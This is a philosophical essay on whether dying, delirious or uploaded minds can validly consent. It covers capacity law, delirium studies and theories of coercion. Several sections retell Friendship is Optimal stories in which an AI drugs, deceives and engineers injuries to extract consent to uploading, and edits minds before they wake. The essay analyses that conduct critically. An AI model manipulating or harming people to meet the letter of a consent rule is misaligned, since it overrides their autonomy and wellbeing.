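# Consent by Dying, Uploaded and Simulated Minds

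## Consent, uploading and the permission rule

Consent is an act or state of mind by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. A patient's agreement, for example, makes an operation treatment rather than assault. Uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would turn a particular person's brain into a computer model detailed enough to think and act as they would. The model is called an upload, or emulation, and the biological person it came from is the original. The operator, the human or AI in control of the computer, could edit an upload's memories or preferences much as one edits a file. An obvious safeguard is a permission rule, under which nobody may alter a person's mind without that person's permission. Its protection depends on what counts as permission, which is least certain for the people who would need the rule most. Someone who is dying may be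 confused, frightened or barely able to speak. An upload would have to give or refuse permission to an operator that could also alter the mind making the decision.

### Two stories about an AI that needs a yes

A well-known fictional version of the problem appears in *Friendship is Optimal*, a story that the pseudonymous author Iceman published in late 2012. In it, a games company builds an AI, Celest-A.I., to run an online game based on the cartoon series My Little Pony. The AI's only goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It invents uploading because it can satisfy people's values far more thoroughly when their minds run inside the game. Its creator, Hanna, built in some limits, including a rule that it must have a person's consent before it uploads them.

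According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a plot summary by fans, the consent required for uploading need not be informed. Repeating the right words is enough, however little the speaker understands and whatever state they are in. Lars, who handles the company's business side, becomes drunk after one virtual beer at an upload centre, and the story hints that the AI put alcohol directly into his bloodstream to make him easier to persuade. A separate, stricter limit applies to changes to a mind. The person must give verbal or written consent and must also want the change "at their fundamental level".

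In *Глава 5. Что выдержит рынок?* ("What Will the Market Bear?"), a Russian translation of the story's fifth chapter, the AI tells Lars that its first subjects were dying people. Its scan destroys the brain, and it says that it had to experiment on humans sooner or later and that people who would soon die anyway were the best choice. It told them they had a five per cent chance of survival and promised to do everything it could for anyone who signed, and 129 people did. The fourteenth was the first whose mind survived the transfer. After the fortieth, the AI put the odds of success at 95 per cent. Twenty-three people with terminal cancer died in the process. Lars says he would never have agreed to be a guinea pig, and the AI replies that he would probably have reconsidered if he had been close to death.

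*Always Say No*, a sequel by another fan author, Defoloce, is about a man in that position. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No*, most people have uploaded and civilisation has largely collapsed. Greg, a former soldier, escorts people who want to upload but cannot reach a centre, and he refuses every time the AI offers to upload him. The AI says, "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent." Once it has robots to do Greg's work, it tries to get him to catch a deadly influenza. When that fails, it lets him lose an arm and part of a leg in an explosion, so that he must upload or bleed to death. A robot makes him a last offer, and he ends up uploaded.

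Neither story is evidence about how real AI systems behave, and Iceman no longer thinks that AI works the way his story imagined. His *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) points out that the image generators of the day contained nothing that makes plans and compares them against a goal, and that GPT-4 gives a pretty good answer when asked what people want. The stories are useful for a narrower reason, which is that they describe an operator that follows a consent rule to the letter and is clever enough to bring about the consent it needs. In the fifth chapter, the AI explains that it decides people will upload, and that they then agree. Ordinary consent rules rest on the assumption that whoever asks has limited power over the answer.

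### What consent does, and what it takes

In *Defective Normative Powers*, the philosopher Renzo imagines someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. The owner agrees, which releases the borrower from a duty not to take it. Taking the car may still be wrong on balance if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car that week. Consent makes the act permissible *pro tanto*, meaning that it removes the owner's own claim as an objection but leaves any other objections in place.

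The same holds for a scan that destroys the brain. One of Lars's first thoughts in the fifth chapter is that people will regard it as murder. Valid consent would answer the complaint the person being scanned could have made. It would not settle whether the scan kills that person, what the person owed to any children, or whether a state should license the procedure, as Japan does in the story in return for forty per cent of the fee.

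Consent is valid only when the person gives it with enough capacity, information and freedom, and other people can act on it only if the person expresses it in a way they can recognise.

Mental capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. It can come and go within a day, and a person may have it for a simple choice but lack it for a hard one. Lars clearly lacks capacity when drunk, and TV Tropes remarks that most legal and ethical systems would not count his agreement as consent. The fifth chapter has a harder case, in which a depressed programmer in Seattle writes an AI to make everyone smile. He then learns from Celest-A.I. that his creation was about to have him release a virus that locks human jaws in a permanent grin. He becomes so miserable that Celest-A.I. easily talks him into uploading. His misery plainly affected the decision,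 but he may still have been able to understand and weigh it. A test that ruled out everyone in despair would also rule out many dying people.

Theorists disagree about why missing information spoils consent. Some think consent is invalid if the person asking for it got it by breaking a duty not to deceive. Others think people must be aware of certain features of an act to consent to it, whoever is to blame for their ignorance. These accounts can judge Celest-A.I.'s uploads differently, because it seldom lies outright and works mostly by omission and exact wording. If its only duty is to avoid lying, most of the people it uploads have validly consented. If people must also understand that the scan destroys the brain and that they will wake with altered tastes, anyone who has missed either point has not validly consented.

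Laypeople use the word "consent" more loosely than theorists do. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers tested more than two dozen scenarios and found that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud. An AI that learned the word from everyday talk might therefore arrive at a definition uncomfortably close to Celest-A.I.'s. That would not make the definition safe to act on, because one can coherently say that a fraud victim consented and was still wronged by the fraudster.

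The stories test voluntariness more than any other condition. Celest-A.I. may not directly coerce anyone into uploading, but nothing stops it from arranging events so that a person has no tolerable alternative. Lars protests that this is no different from coercion, and the AI replies that it doesn't meet the definition in its programming. The cancer patients and Greg all had to choose between uploading and dying. The AI had no part in the patients' cancer, but it let Greg walk into the explosion so that he would face that choice, and many people would therefore give his consent less weight. Hanna's upload is harder to fault. She had refused until the AI told her that it must obey a shutdown order from the company's chief executive, even one given under duress, and that powerful people stood to lose a great deal from mass uploading. The danger that persuaded her was real, though the AI's plans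 had created it.

Expression is the least obvious of the four conditions because in daily life it usually accompanies the other three. *Do you read me?*, a paper on consent as a legal notion, distinguishes a consenting state of mind (going along with a plan), behaviour that reveals that state, and the deliberate act of communicating it. On this view, the communication often matters as evidence of the state of mind, and people frequently consent without communicating it. Celest-A.I.'s rule for uploads requires the communication but not the state of mind. It therefore wrongly lets the AI take people who said the words without meaning them, and wrongly excludes a dying person who wants to upload but can no longer speak or write. Philosophers disagree about how far words alone can constitute consent.

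### What uploading would involve

To make an upload, engineers would have to record a brain in enough detail to trace its neurons and their connections, work out from the record how each cell behaves, and simulate the whole brain. In the leading proposals, recording the brain destroys it, because the microscopes that best resolve synapses, the junctions between neurons, work on thin slices of preserved tissue.

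As of October 2026 nobody has uploaded a human mind, and the published science is a long way from it. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain in *Nature*, with roughly 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even a complete wiring diagram would not be enough for an emulation, because images of dead tissue do not directly show how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with experience.

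Some people already make a decision of this kind. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, stores its members' bodies or brains at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that future technology will revive them. A member who hopes to be revived as an upload has to agree now to a procedure that nobody can yet describe.

Whether the scan destroys the brain matters for consent. If it does, no original is left to object or have second thoughts, and only the upload can speak for the original. A scan that spared the brain would leave both the original and the upload, who might disagree.

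### The permission rule at three moments

Celest-A.I. is the sole judge of whether it has kept its own rules. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction written as a guide for people who run copies of an emulation named LoadBear, has a version of the permission rule in which outsiders check the operator. Anyone who wants to edit a running LoadBear must first get its permission or have a recognised third party verify that the edit is necessary under one of the legal principles on when editing a mind without its consent is the least bad option. Operators must also give each copy uncensored access to at least one outside body from a list that includes the governments of Canada and Ontario.

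Neither version specifies when the operator has to ask for permission. The operator might need it before uploading a person, when the upload first wakes, and before each later change.

Before the upload, the person giving consent is biological and has relatives, doctors and courts within reach. The operator does not yet have access to the person's mind and must rely on what the person says and does. Consent authorises something irreversible, and it may authorise more than the person realises. In Iceman's story, as TV Tropes describes it, the transfer itself rewrites part of the mind, so that people wake already able to move a pony's body and attracted to ponies. Either their consent to uploading covers those changes, or the operator makes them without permission, because the upload that might have agreed to them is not running yet.

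The first waking looks like the natural time to put that right. *Friendship is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens*, another story in the same setting, by Chatoyance, follows Síofra Aisling, a woman of forty-six, through it. Before Celest-A.I. wakes her, it installs an improved standard version of the parts of her brain pattern that all humans share. It also repairs the damage from small strokes and falls, and restores the half of her sense of smell that she lost in a childhood bicycle accident. She feels at home in her new body at once because, the AI explains, she would not have valued learning to walk again. She barely remembers agreeing to any of it. The AI tells her that memories of the last minutes before an upload seldom survive because they have too little time to consolidate. It assures her that she stated her wish in a clear and firm voice, but the AI needed her consent and is her only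 witness that she gave it.

By bedtime she is ashamed of having hesitated. Her approval is a later endorsement, given only after the change and by a mind that the operator had already adjusted to be comfortable. *The Elysium Proposal*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case in which a rule requires every created mind to consent enthusiastically to its own creation. An AI that wants to hurt a man named Steve can comply by designing a mind that would consent and that serves its purpose. An upload's operator has less freedom, because the upload must still resemble the original, but each adjustment before waking gives the operator some influence over what the upload will say. A question asked at first waking can only be about whether to go on running, and in what form, because the uploading has already happened.

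People usually imagine the permission rule applying to later changes, and Lars's case is a warning about those. He spends a wretched first month as a pony. Then he learns that the AI could have altered him to enjoy it, and that he would have refused if it had offered at the start. He asks why it did not arrange things so that he would come to want the alteration. The AI stares at him until he realizes that it did. He asks for the change, and the AI makes it. This satisfies even the stricter of the AI's two limits, because he wants the change and says so. LoadBear's uncensored line to an outside body is meant for cases like this, but it would help only if that body could tell a month of ordinary unhappiness from one the operator had arranged.

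The same standard need not apply at all three moments, partly because the operator's knowledge and power grow together. In Chatoyance's story, the AI cannot say what the woman was thinking when she agreed to upload, because it was not yet connected to her mind, but it follows her every thought from the moment she wakes. Once the upload is running, such an operator has little reason to rely on words alone, since it can check whether the wish is really there. It can therefore meet a requirement to confirm that the wish is deep and settled, which would be unreasonable at a deathbed. But an operator that can read a wish so closely is also well placed to have produced it. Freedom from pressure, which a hospital and a family can partly secure for the original, therefore becomes the hardest condition to establish for the upload.

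The consequences of a mistake differ as well. If an operator wrongly rejects a dying person's consent, that person is gone, and if it wrongly accepts it, it has destroyed a brain against its owner's will. It may have only minutes to decide. With most later changes, an operator that doubts the upload's consent can leave the upload as it is and ask again next week, perhaps after someone independent has spoken to it. It can therefore require much better consent than anyone could hope for at a deathbed. Waiting does not help an upload too damaged ever to answer, and a permission rule without an equivalent of LoadBear's third-party clause would forbid anyone to repair it.

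## Mental capacity and what delirium does to it

An operator at a deathbed would have to judge whether a very ill person can still decide for themselves, as doctors already do. Doctors test the abilities a patient uses to reach a choice, whether or not the choice is a good one. Delirium makes this test hard to apply because it is common near death and can lift and return within an afternoon.

### The four abilities

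The usual test of mental capacity requires that a patient be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about the options and express a choice. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso gave an early statement of it in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). Appelbaum's *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007) lists questions that a clinician can use to assess each ability.

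To test understanding, the clinician asks the patient to explain in their own words what the doctor has told them about the illness, the treatment and the alternatives. Someone considering an upload would have to be able to explain, though not in technical detail, that the scan destroys the brain, that a computer model would run afterwards, and that they will soon die of their illness if they decline.

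A suitable question for testing appreciation is "What do you believe is wrong with your health now?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat what they had told her but didn't believe it, and she talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. Appreciation does not require agreeing with the doctor, so a Christian Scientist who trusts prayer over surgery can pass. Someone who says that an upload would be a stranger with their memories can also pass, because that is a philosophical view many people share, but someone who expects to wake from the scan in their own garden, cured, does not understand what is being offered. Some theorists also want patients to be able to imagine how each possible future would feel. That requirement would disqualify everyone, because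 people do this badly even for ordinary futures and nobody has ever been an upload.

To assess a patient's reasoning, the clinician asks how they reached the decision and what makes one option better than another. Appelbaum opens with the example of a 75-year-old woman who refuses to have a gangrenous foot amputated because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor may think this a poor reason, but patients are entitled to make unreasonable choices. She has also become more confused over the past year and seems depressed. These are good reasons to assess her capacity, but they do not prove that she lacks it.

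The last question is what the patient has decided. The patient does not have to answer in words. If illness makes them keep changing their answer, they may lack capacity even though each answer is clear.

When a case is difficult or likely to reach a court, clinicians can use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview that takes about twenty minutes. It scores each ability separately but gives no overall verdict, so the assessor has to reach one by weighing the scores with everything else they know. Bertrand, van Duinkerken and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, gave the interview to 71 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. They averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but 3.3 out of 8 for reasoning. A clear answer is therefore weak evidence that someone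 has thought the matter through. Celest-A.I.'s rule for uploads requires only that a person say the right words, so it tests the ability that these patients had kept best.

### Why capacity belongs to a decision and a time

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, capacity depends on the decision and on when it is made. Under section 2, a person lacks capacity in relation to a particular matter if, "at the material time", an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to decide it. The impairment may be permanent or temporary. Under section 3, a person is unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information for a short period can be enough. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice.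 A dying person would therefore have to understand that putting off a decision about uploading may in effect be a refusal.

Section 1 requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless someone shows otherwise. Before concluding that a person lacks capacity, they must take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. Anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not.

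The law starts from this presumption because most adults can make most of their own decisions, and because a wrong finding of incapacity takes away a person's control over their own life. Without it, any patient whose decision surprised a doctor might have to prove that they had the capacity to make it. Appelbaum concludes that only people whose abilities are at the very bottom of the range should count as incompetent.

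The presumption of capacity matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Kotzé, Roos and Ehlers (2021), in *End-of-Life Decision-Making Capacity in Older People With Serious Mental Illness*, assessed 100 patients over sixty at a South African psychiatric hospital. They judged that 65 could make end-of-life decisions and 31 could not, and were unsure about four. In their analysis, they counted those four as lacking capacity because they thought such high risks called for caution. Under the English Act, these four would keep the right to decide unless someone produced more evidence that they lacked capacity. Doubtful cases would probably be far more common among dying people, so it matters a good deal whether the presumption should weaken as the stakes rise.

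### Whether riskier choices should demand more capacity

Mental abilities come in degrees, but either the patient or someone else must have the final say, so doctors need a threshold for capacity. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that this threshold should rise with the risk of the patient's choice. On their sliding scale, a patient who accepts a safe and effective treatment needs only modest abilities, while one who refuses it and will die as a result needs greater ones. Appelbaum thinks this reflects how courts behave, and would require the woman with the gangrenous foot to perform relatively well on the test because her life is at stake. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, likewise finds some agreement across legal systems that more serious and longer-lasting interventions call for stricter conditions.

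The main objection is that the scale can make a person competent to say yes but not to say no. *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (Pugh, 2024) gives the example of Joe, who needs a simple, safe operation that may save his life. On the scale, Joe might have enough capacity to accept the operation but too little to refuse it. Yet he needs the same information for either answer, so it is hard to see how he could understand it well enough for one and not the other. If only one answer can count, asking him seems like a formality. The philosopher Mark Wicclair raised this objection against Brock, and Ian Wilks replied in *The Debate over Risk‐related Standards of Competence* (1997).

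Wilks later compared the patient to a moderately skilled acrobat, who may be competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one. Rob Lawlor borrowed a comedian's sketch in which an inquisitor offers people cake or death, and suggested that choosing death takes more capacity than choosing cake. Pugh finds the examples appealing but misleading. Part of walking a tightrope well is not getting hurt, whereas people can decide for themselves and still decide badly. If capacity included choosing safely, doctors could overrule anyone whose choice they considered dangerous.

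Thomas Douglas's reply, in *The Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, is about the test for capacity, not capacity itself. Any test will sometimes pass people who lack the abilities it is meant to detect. If they refuse a treatment, they go without something they probably need, whereas if they accept, they usually get a treatment that is good for them anyway. Doctors therefore have reason to set a higher pass mark for refusals. Pugh objects that Douglas considers only people who are wrongly passed. A higher pass mark also fails more people who can decide, and operating on a capable person who refused is a serious wrong.

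*Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also treats the asymmetry as a matter of evidence. It derives the higher standard from the presumption of capacity and the idea of what a reasonable person would do. On one reading, a choice that few reasonable people would make gives some reason to check whether the person has capacity, while an ordinary choice does not.

Pugh's own proposal is to keep the same threshold for capacity but require better evidence when more is at stake. He adapts the case of Elliot, an elderly man who had agreed to live in a care home but, now in hospital with a broken leg, says he won't go back. The nurses think he is confused and depressed. They could ask a specialist in old-age psychiatry to see him, and ask his daughter what he has wanted over the years. This might show that he lacks capacity or that the nurses were wrong. It also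 takes time and money and may upset him, so nobody would do it for a minor decision. Wilks had argued that checking a standard less carefully amounts to lowering it, as when a teacher sets an easier exam. Pugh answers that passing an easy exam doesn't mean a student has learned the material.

Pugh's proposal suits uploading better than the others, which all depend on knowing which answer is the dangerous one. That is obvious in Joe's case, but with an upload it depends on whether the patient survives the process. Refusing is fatal if they do, whereas accepting ends whatever life they had left if the upload is only a copy. An operator using the sliding scale would have to settle that question before deciding how much capacity to demand, even though the patient's own view ought to count in settling it. Under Pugh's rule, the operator can treat both answers as grave and look for good evidence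 either way. But good evidence takes time to gather, and a dying patient may not have much left.

### How delirium affects a decision

Delirium is an acute, fluctuating disturbance of attention and awareness caused by illness, drugs or injury. It usually develops over hours or days, whereas most dementia takes months or years. Infection, lack of oxygen, failing kidneys, opioids and sedatives can all contribute, and a dying person may have several of these at once. Doctors ordinarily treat delirium without waiting for the patient's consent, and treatment sometimes restores the patient's ability to consent.

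Attention is typically the first thing to fail. The patient loses track of a sentence, answers the previous question or turns towards every noise in the corridor. This damages some of the four abilities more than others. To understand an explanation, a person has to hold on to the beginning until they reach the end, and to reason about two options they have to keep both in mind. Saying yes takes very little attention. Bertrand and colleagues found that patients who were better at repeating strings of digits backwards, a test of attention and working memory, tended to do better at understanding and reasoning, but not at expressing a choice. The correlations were weak, at about 0.25, and the patients had Alzheimer's disease, so the study supports the point about delirium only loosely.

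Poor memory is a different problem from the inattention of delirium. For *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* (2020), Poppe, Elger and colleagues interviewed Swiss physicians about difficult cases. One concerned a patient with mild dementia who refused chemotherapy because it would make her hair fall out. After every appointment she forgot what the physician had told her, and he had to start again at the next one. She always reached the same decision, and he judged her capable of making it. She could pay attention throughout each conversation, whereas a delirious patient may be unable to follow even one.

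Delirium can make people restless, frightened and loud, which staff notice. In the quiet form, called hypoactive delirium, the patient lies still, speaks little and responds slowly. Staff often miss it because it looks like tiredness or low mood. This form is more dangerous for consent because a patient who quietly agrees gives staff no reason to check their capacity.

Short bedside tests help detect delirium. In the Confusion Assessment Method, the assessor looks for a sudden or fluctuating change in the patient's mental state together with poor attention, and then for either disorganised thinking or an altered level of alertness. The 4AT takes a couple of minutes. The assessor notes how alert the patient is, asks their age, their date of birth, where they are and what year it is, has them recite the months backwards, and finds out whether their mental state has recently changed. These tests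 do not measure capacity. Appelbaum notes that no diagnosis always means that a conscious patient lacks capacity, so a failed test is a reason to go on to the four questions.

The severity of delirium can change within hours. In a lucid interval, the patient can pay attention and hold a sensible conversation, but the delirium may return by evening. *Admission to intensive care*, a recent article on very old patients, therefore calls for repeated assessment and warns that a conscious patient may still lack capacity. Few critically ill older patients retain capacity, but staff can help by relieving pain, protecting sleep and dealing with poor sight or hearing. Appelbaum advises at least two assessments at different times, where possible, before concluding that a patient lacks capacity. Poppe and colleagues go further. If attention or memory fluctuates, they would repeat the whole consent process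 at two or more different times before a final decision, which would also help identify consent given when the patient's thinking was impaired.

### How common delirium is, and how often doctors miss incapacity

In 2000, the palliative care physician Peter Lawlor and his colleagues published a prospective study of 104 patients with advanced cancer in an acute palliative care unit. On admission, 44 of them had delirium, and 27 of the other 60 developed it later. Of the 52 patients who died in the unit, 46 were delirious at the end. Yet about half of the 94 recorded episodes were reversible, and delirium often lifted before the final episode. The rate among all dying people may be lower, because specialist units tend to admit the most difficult cases.

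Kaspers, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues (2013), in *Decision-making capacity and communication about care of older people*, studied a broader group. They sent questionnaires to relatives of people who had died while taking part in a long-running Dutch study of ageing, and had usable answers about 165 deaths. According to the relatives, 27 per cent of the patients had limited capacity more than a month before death, and 67 per cent did during the last week. When capacity failed only in that week, the relatives most often attributed it to unconsciousness (52 per cent) or being dazed (40 per cent). Only 12 per cent mentioned confusion. Nobody tested these patients for delirium, and a family could easily describe its quiet form as being dazed. The relatives also reported that 24 per cent stayed lucid until shortly before death. An operator that ignored everything people said in their last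 week would ignore many who could still decide.

A doctor's impression is not a safe guide to capacity either. Laura Sessums and colleagues reviewed the research in 2011 and estimated that 26 per cent of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with about 3 per cent of healthy older people. Doctors recognised the problem in only 42 per cent of the patients who had it. At those rates, doctors seeing 100 inpatients would spot 11 of the 26 who lacked capacity and miss 15. About one in six of the patients who had raised no concern would be unable to make the decision in front of them. Another study, described by Appelbaum, estimated that as many as 48 per cent of 302 acute medical inpatients were incompetent to consent, and their clinical teams had identified about a quarter of these.

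Doctors also disagree with one another about capacity. Appelbaum reports a study in which five physicians watched recordings of capacity assessments and rated the patients. Their agreement was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving physicians specific legal standards raised it to 0.46. This is a good reason to ask all four questions in a fixed form, especially when the patient seems fine.

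A careful capacity assessment achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Persistent Delirium in the Elderly*, a recent case report, describes a woman whose doctors assessed her capacity many times. She refused important tests and treatment during periods when she was recorded as lacking the capacity to refuse them.

### One patient's afternoon

Suppose a man with advanced cancer is in a hospice and has the chance to become an upload. At 2 pm a nurse explains the scan and he says yes. At 3 pm she asks him to recite the months backwards, and he gets as far as October, then starts talking about a train. At 5 pm he recites them without trouble and asks whether he has been talking nonsense.

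The nurse should rely on the answer he gives at five, provided she asks him afresh. He may not remember the earlier conversation, so "Do you still agree?" would be the wrong question. She explains the scan again and goes through the four questions. He tells her that his brain will be destroyed and that he isn't sure the upload would be him, but that he would rather take the chance than leave his granddaughter with nobody to talk to. That is valid consent, assuming nobody has pressed or misled him. Five o'clock is now the material time, and the failed test at three is only a reason to be careful. If he is up to it, it would be worth having someone else talk to him again half an hour later. His consent remains valid if the delirium returns at six, just as a patient's consent to surgery remains valid once the anaesthetic takes effect.

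Whatever he said at three should not count as consent. The attention test did not show that he lacked capacity, and the nurse would have had to ask the four questions to be sure. But a man who cannot get from October back to September is very unlikely to be able to weigh a procedure that would destroy his brain. A shouted "no" at three would not have been a valid refusal either, though the nurse might still have learned something from it about what he wanted.

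The 2 pm answer is the hardest to judge. The presumption of capacity favours it, but delirium tends to come on over hours, and he may already have been quietly delirious when he agreed. If the nurse recorded sensible answers to the four questions, she has direct evidence of his capacity at two, which should outweigh an inference from his state an hour later. His consent would then be valid even if he never had another lucid moment. If she recorded only that he said yes, that is weak evidence against the failed test, because a patient whose attention is failing can often still say yes. Nobody should destroy his brain on that evidence while there is a reasonable chance of a better answer at five.

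Repeated asking also carries a risk, because an operator that wanted a yes could ask every half hour until it got one. To guard against this, the assessor should judge the man's capacity before hearing his answer and apply the same threshold whichever way he decides. If he is lucid at five and says no, he has validly refused, and the operator should not keep asking in the hope of a different answer.

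Delirium usually makes consent invalid, but not always. Someone with mild delirium may be able to decide that they want a drink or that their daughter should stay the night. Uploading is a much harder decision, because the patient has to understand an unfamiliar procedure and weigh an outcome that nobody can be sure of. In practice, a delirious person can validly consent to uploading only during a lucid interval, and somebody has to be there to recognise the interval and ask.

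## Agreeing to something in order not to die

A dying person may pass every test of capacity and still agree to uploading only because the alternative is death. Suppose Ruth, who is seventy and clear-headed, has a failing heart and a few days to live. She thinks life as an upload would be a poor substitute for the one she has, and she would refuse uploading if she had ten more years. She says yes because she doesn't want to die. Her family might say she had no choice, and wonder whether her consent should count.

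"No choice" could describe three situations. Ruth may have no acceptable alternative because of her heart, which would be true even if nobody had offered her anything. Someone may be threatening to make things worse for her unless she agrees. Or someone may be exploiting her, by using an illness they didn't cause to get terms she would never accept if she were well. Each can occur without the others. For example, a man whose neighbour vows to break his window unless he sells his car faces a threat, but he has a good alternative because he can keep the car and call the police.

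### Desperation and emergency surgery

A man with a burst appendix will probably die unless a surgeon operates that night. He is frightened and in pain, and he signs the consent form because he has no acceptable alternative. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon assaults him by operating. If desperation alone voided consent, surgeons could not get valid consent from patients like him, who need surgery most.

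A competent adult may refuse an operation even if he will die without it, and the surgeon then has to leave him alone. His answer therefore decides whether the surgeon may operate, so the operation is not permissible merely because it saves him. If danger made his answers void, his refusal would be void too, because he is in the same danger whether he says yes or no.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti counts a choice as non-voluntary when a person makes it because every alternative is unacceptable. On that view, neither Ruth nor the appendix patient chooses voluntarily. Anyone who accepts this view must either allow that some non-voluntary consent is valid or forbid the appendix operation, and the first position is much more plausible.

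Other philosophers have denied that fear makes a choice involuntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Aquinas thought that someone who acts to avoid threatened violence still acts voluntarily. Hobbes held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", at least when a person makes one to save their life and no sovereign forbids it. Few people today would hold a robbery victim to a promise, but English judges have come to accept part of this view. Some of them once suggested that duress must completely overwhelm the victim's will. Lennox-King's *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* explains that they now recognise that victims usually submit on purpose, because they realise they have no other practical choice. The contract is voidable because the pressure was also illegitimate.

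Ruth and a robbery victim may therefore be in much the same state of mind, since each understands the situation and picks the lesser evil. The difference is in what somebody else has done. Kiener (2020), in *Consent and living organ donation*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who give an organ to a relative. Some are terrified, and agree because they feel a duty or because their family expects it. Kiener argues that voluntariness is not purely psychological, and that when other people pressure the donor, voluntariness depends critically on the role of the surgeon and the medical team. If Ruth's grandchildren begged her to upload, the operator could take advantage of that, or it could speak to her alone and make it easy for her to refuse.

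### Threats, offers and the baseline

In a 1969 article, also called "Coercion", Robert Nozick proposed that one person coerces another if he credibly announces that he will make some action less attractive and the other avoids it partly for that reason. In Ruth's case, the action would be refusing the upload. But an ordinary offer has the same form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robber and a pharmaceutical company could each say "your money or your life".

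Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the normal course of events. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse is making a threat, because a passer-by who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm. A travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer, because a customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one.

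But "normal" can mean what would probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a swimmer in Ruth's position, exhausted and far from shore, and a man in a boat who will take him in only if he promises to pay $10,000. If "normal" means what would have happened without the boat, the swimmer would have drowned, so the man is making him an offer. If it means what people in boats ought to do, the man is threatening to withhold a rescue that he owes.

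Nozick's best-known case shows why prediction alone is not enough. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but the owner had no right to beat him or to own him. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ, and the slave would obviously prefer a life without beatings.

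Michael Gorr proposed that preferences should settle every case, not only those where the baselines differ. By that standard an electricity company coerces its customers when it warns that it will cut off those who don't pay, because they would rather have free electricity. Ruth would no doubt prefer a free upload too, but it doesn't follow that anyone who charges for one is threatening her.

Harry Frankfurt objected to relying on the normal course of events at all. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, illustrates his objection with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand without the proposer's involvement. This gives the right answer about the slave, since nobody would beat him if the owner were not involved. On the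 same baseline, though, an operator that had nothing to do with Ruth's illness is only making her an offer, whatever it demands, because she would die without it.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer sets the baseline at what the recipient of a proposal has a right to expect. The proposal is a threat if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, and the threat coerces her if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Other philosophers want to define coercion without appealing to rights, partly because a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone legitimately. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Coercion*, points out that these philosophers often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. They may need a moral judgement for that. Their view may well be right about what "coercion" means, but a baseline of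 what others owe Ruth is more useful for deciding whether her consent is valid.

People will disagree about what anyone owes Ruth. If a scan would save her life without much burden on the operator, the operator is like the man in the boat and arguably owes her a rescue. If it would only produce a copy, she has no more claim to it than to a portrait, and the operator can set whatever terms it likes. The operator might not know which is true, but it should not tell Ruth that uploading will save her and then deny that it has any of a rescuer's duties.

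### "£1,000 or no rope"

Judges have long dealt with bargains like this, because ships' masters often make them. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), two ships were sheltering in Holyhead harbour when one dragged her anchors and came dangerously close to the other. Her master signalled for a tug. The tug master's terms were "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

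The tug had not caused the danger, and without it the ships might have been lost. Its master therefore made an offer rather than a threat, judged by what would otherwise have happened. The court still refused to enforce the price, but it did not conclude that the tug had towed the ship without permission or that the owners owed nothing.

Salvage is the rescue of ships and cargo in danger, and courts reward it even if nobody has agreed a price. Courts do not set aside a salvage agreement just because the bargain was unequal, since nearly every such bargain is. In *Cargo ex Woosung* (1876), quoted by Lennox-King, the judge said that, in a sense, "all salvage services are accepted under compulsion", since the owner gives up part of the property to avoid losing all of it. In *The Rialto* (1891), another judge said that courts would not uphold an agreement if the parties were on unequal terms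 and the sum was exorbitant. In an 1876 case, a passing ship would not carry 550 shipwrecked pilgrims to Jeddah for less than £4,000. The wrecked ship's master agreed because he was responsible for their lives, and the court cut the sum to £1,800.

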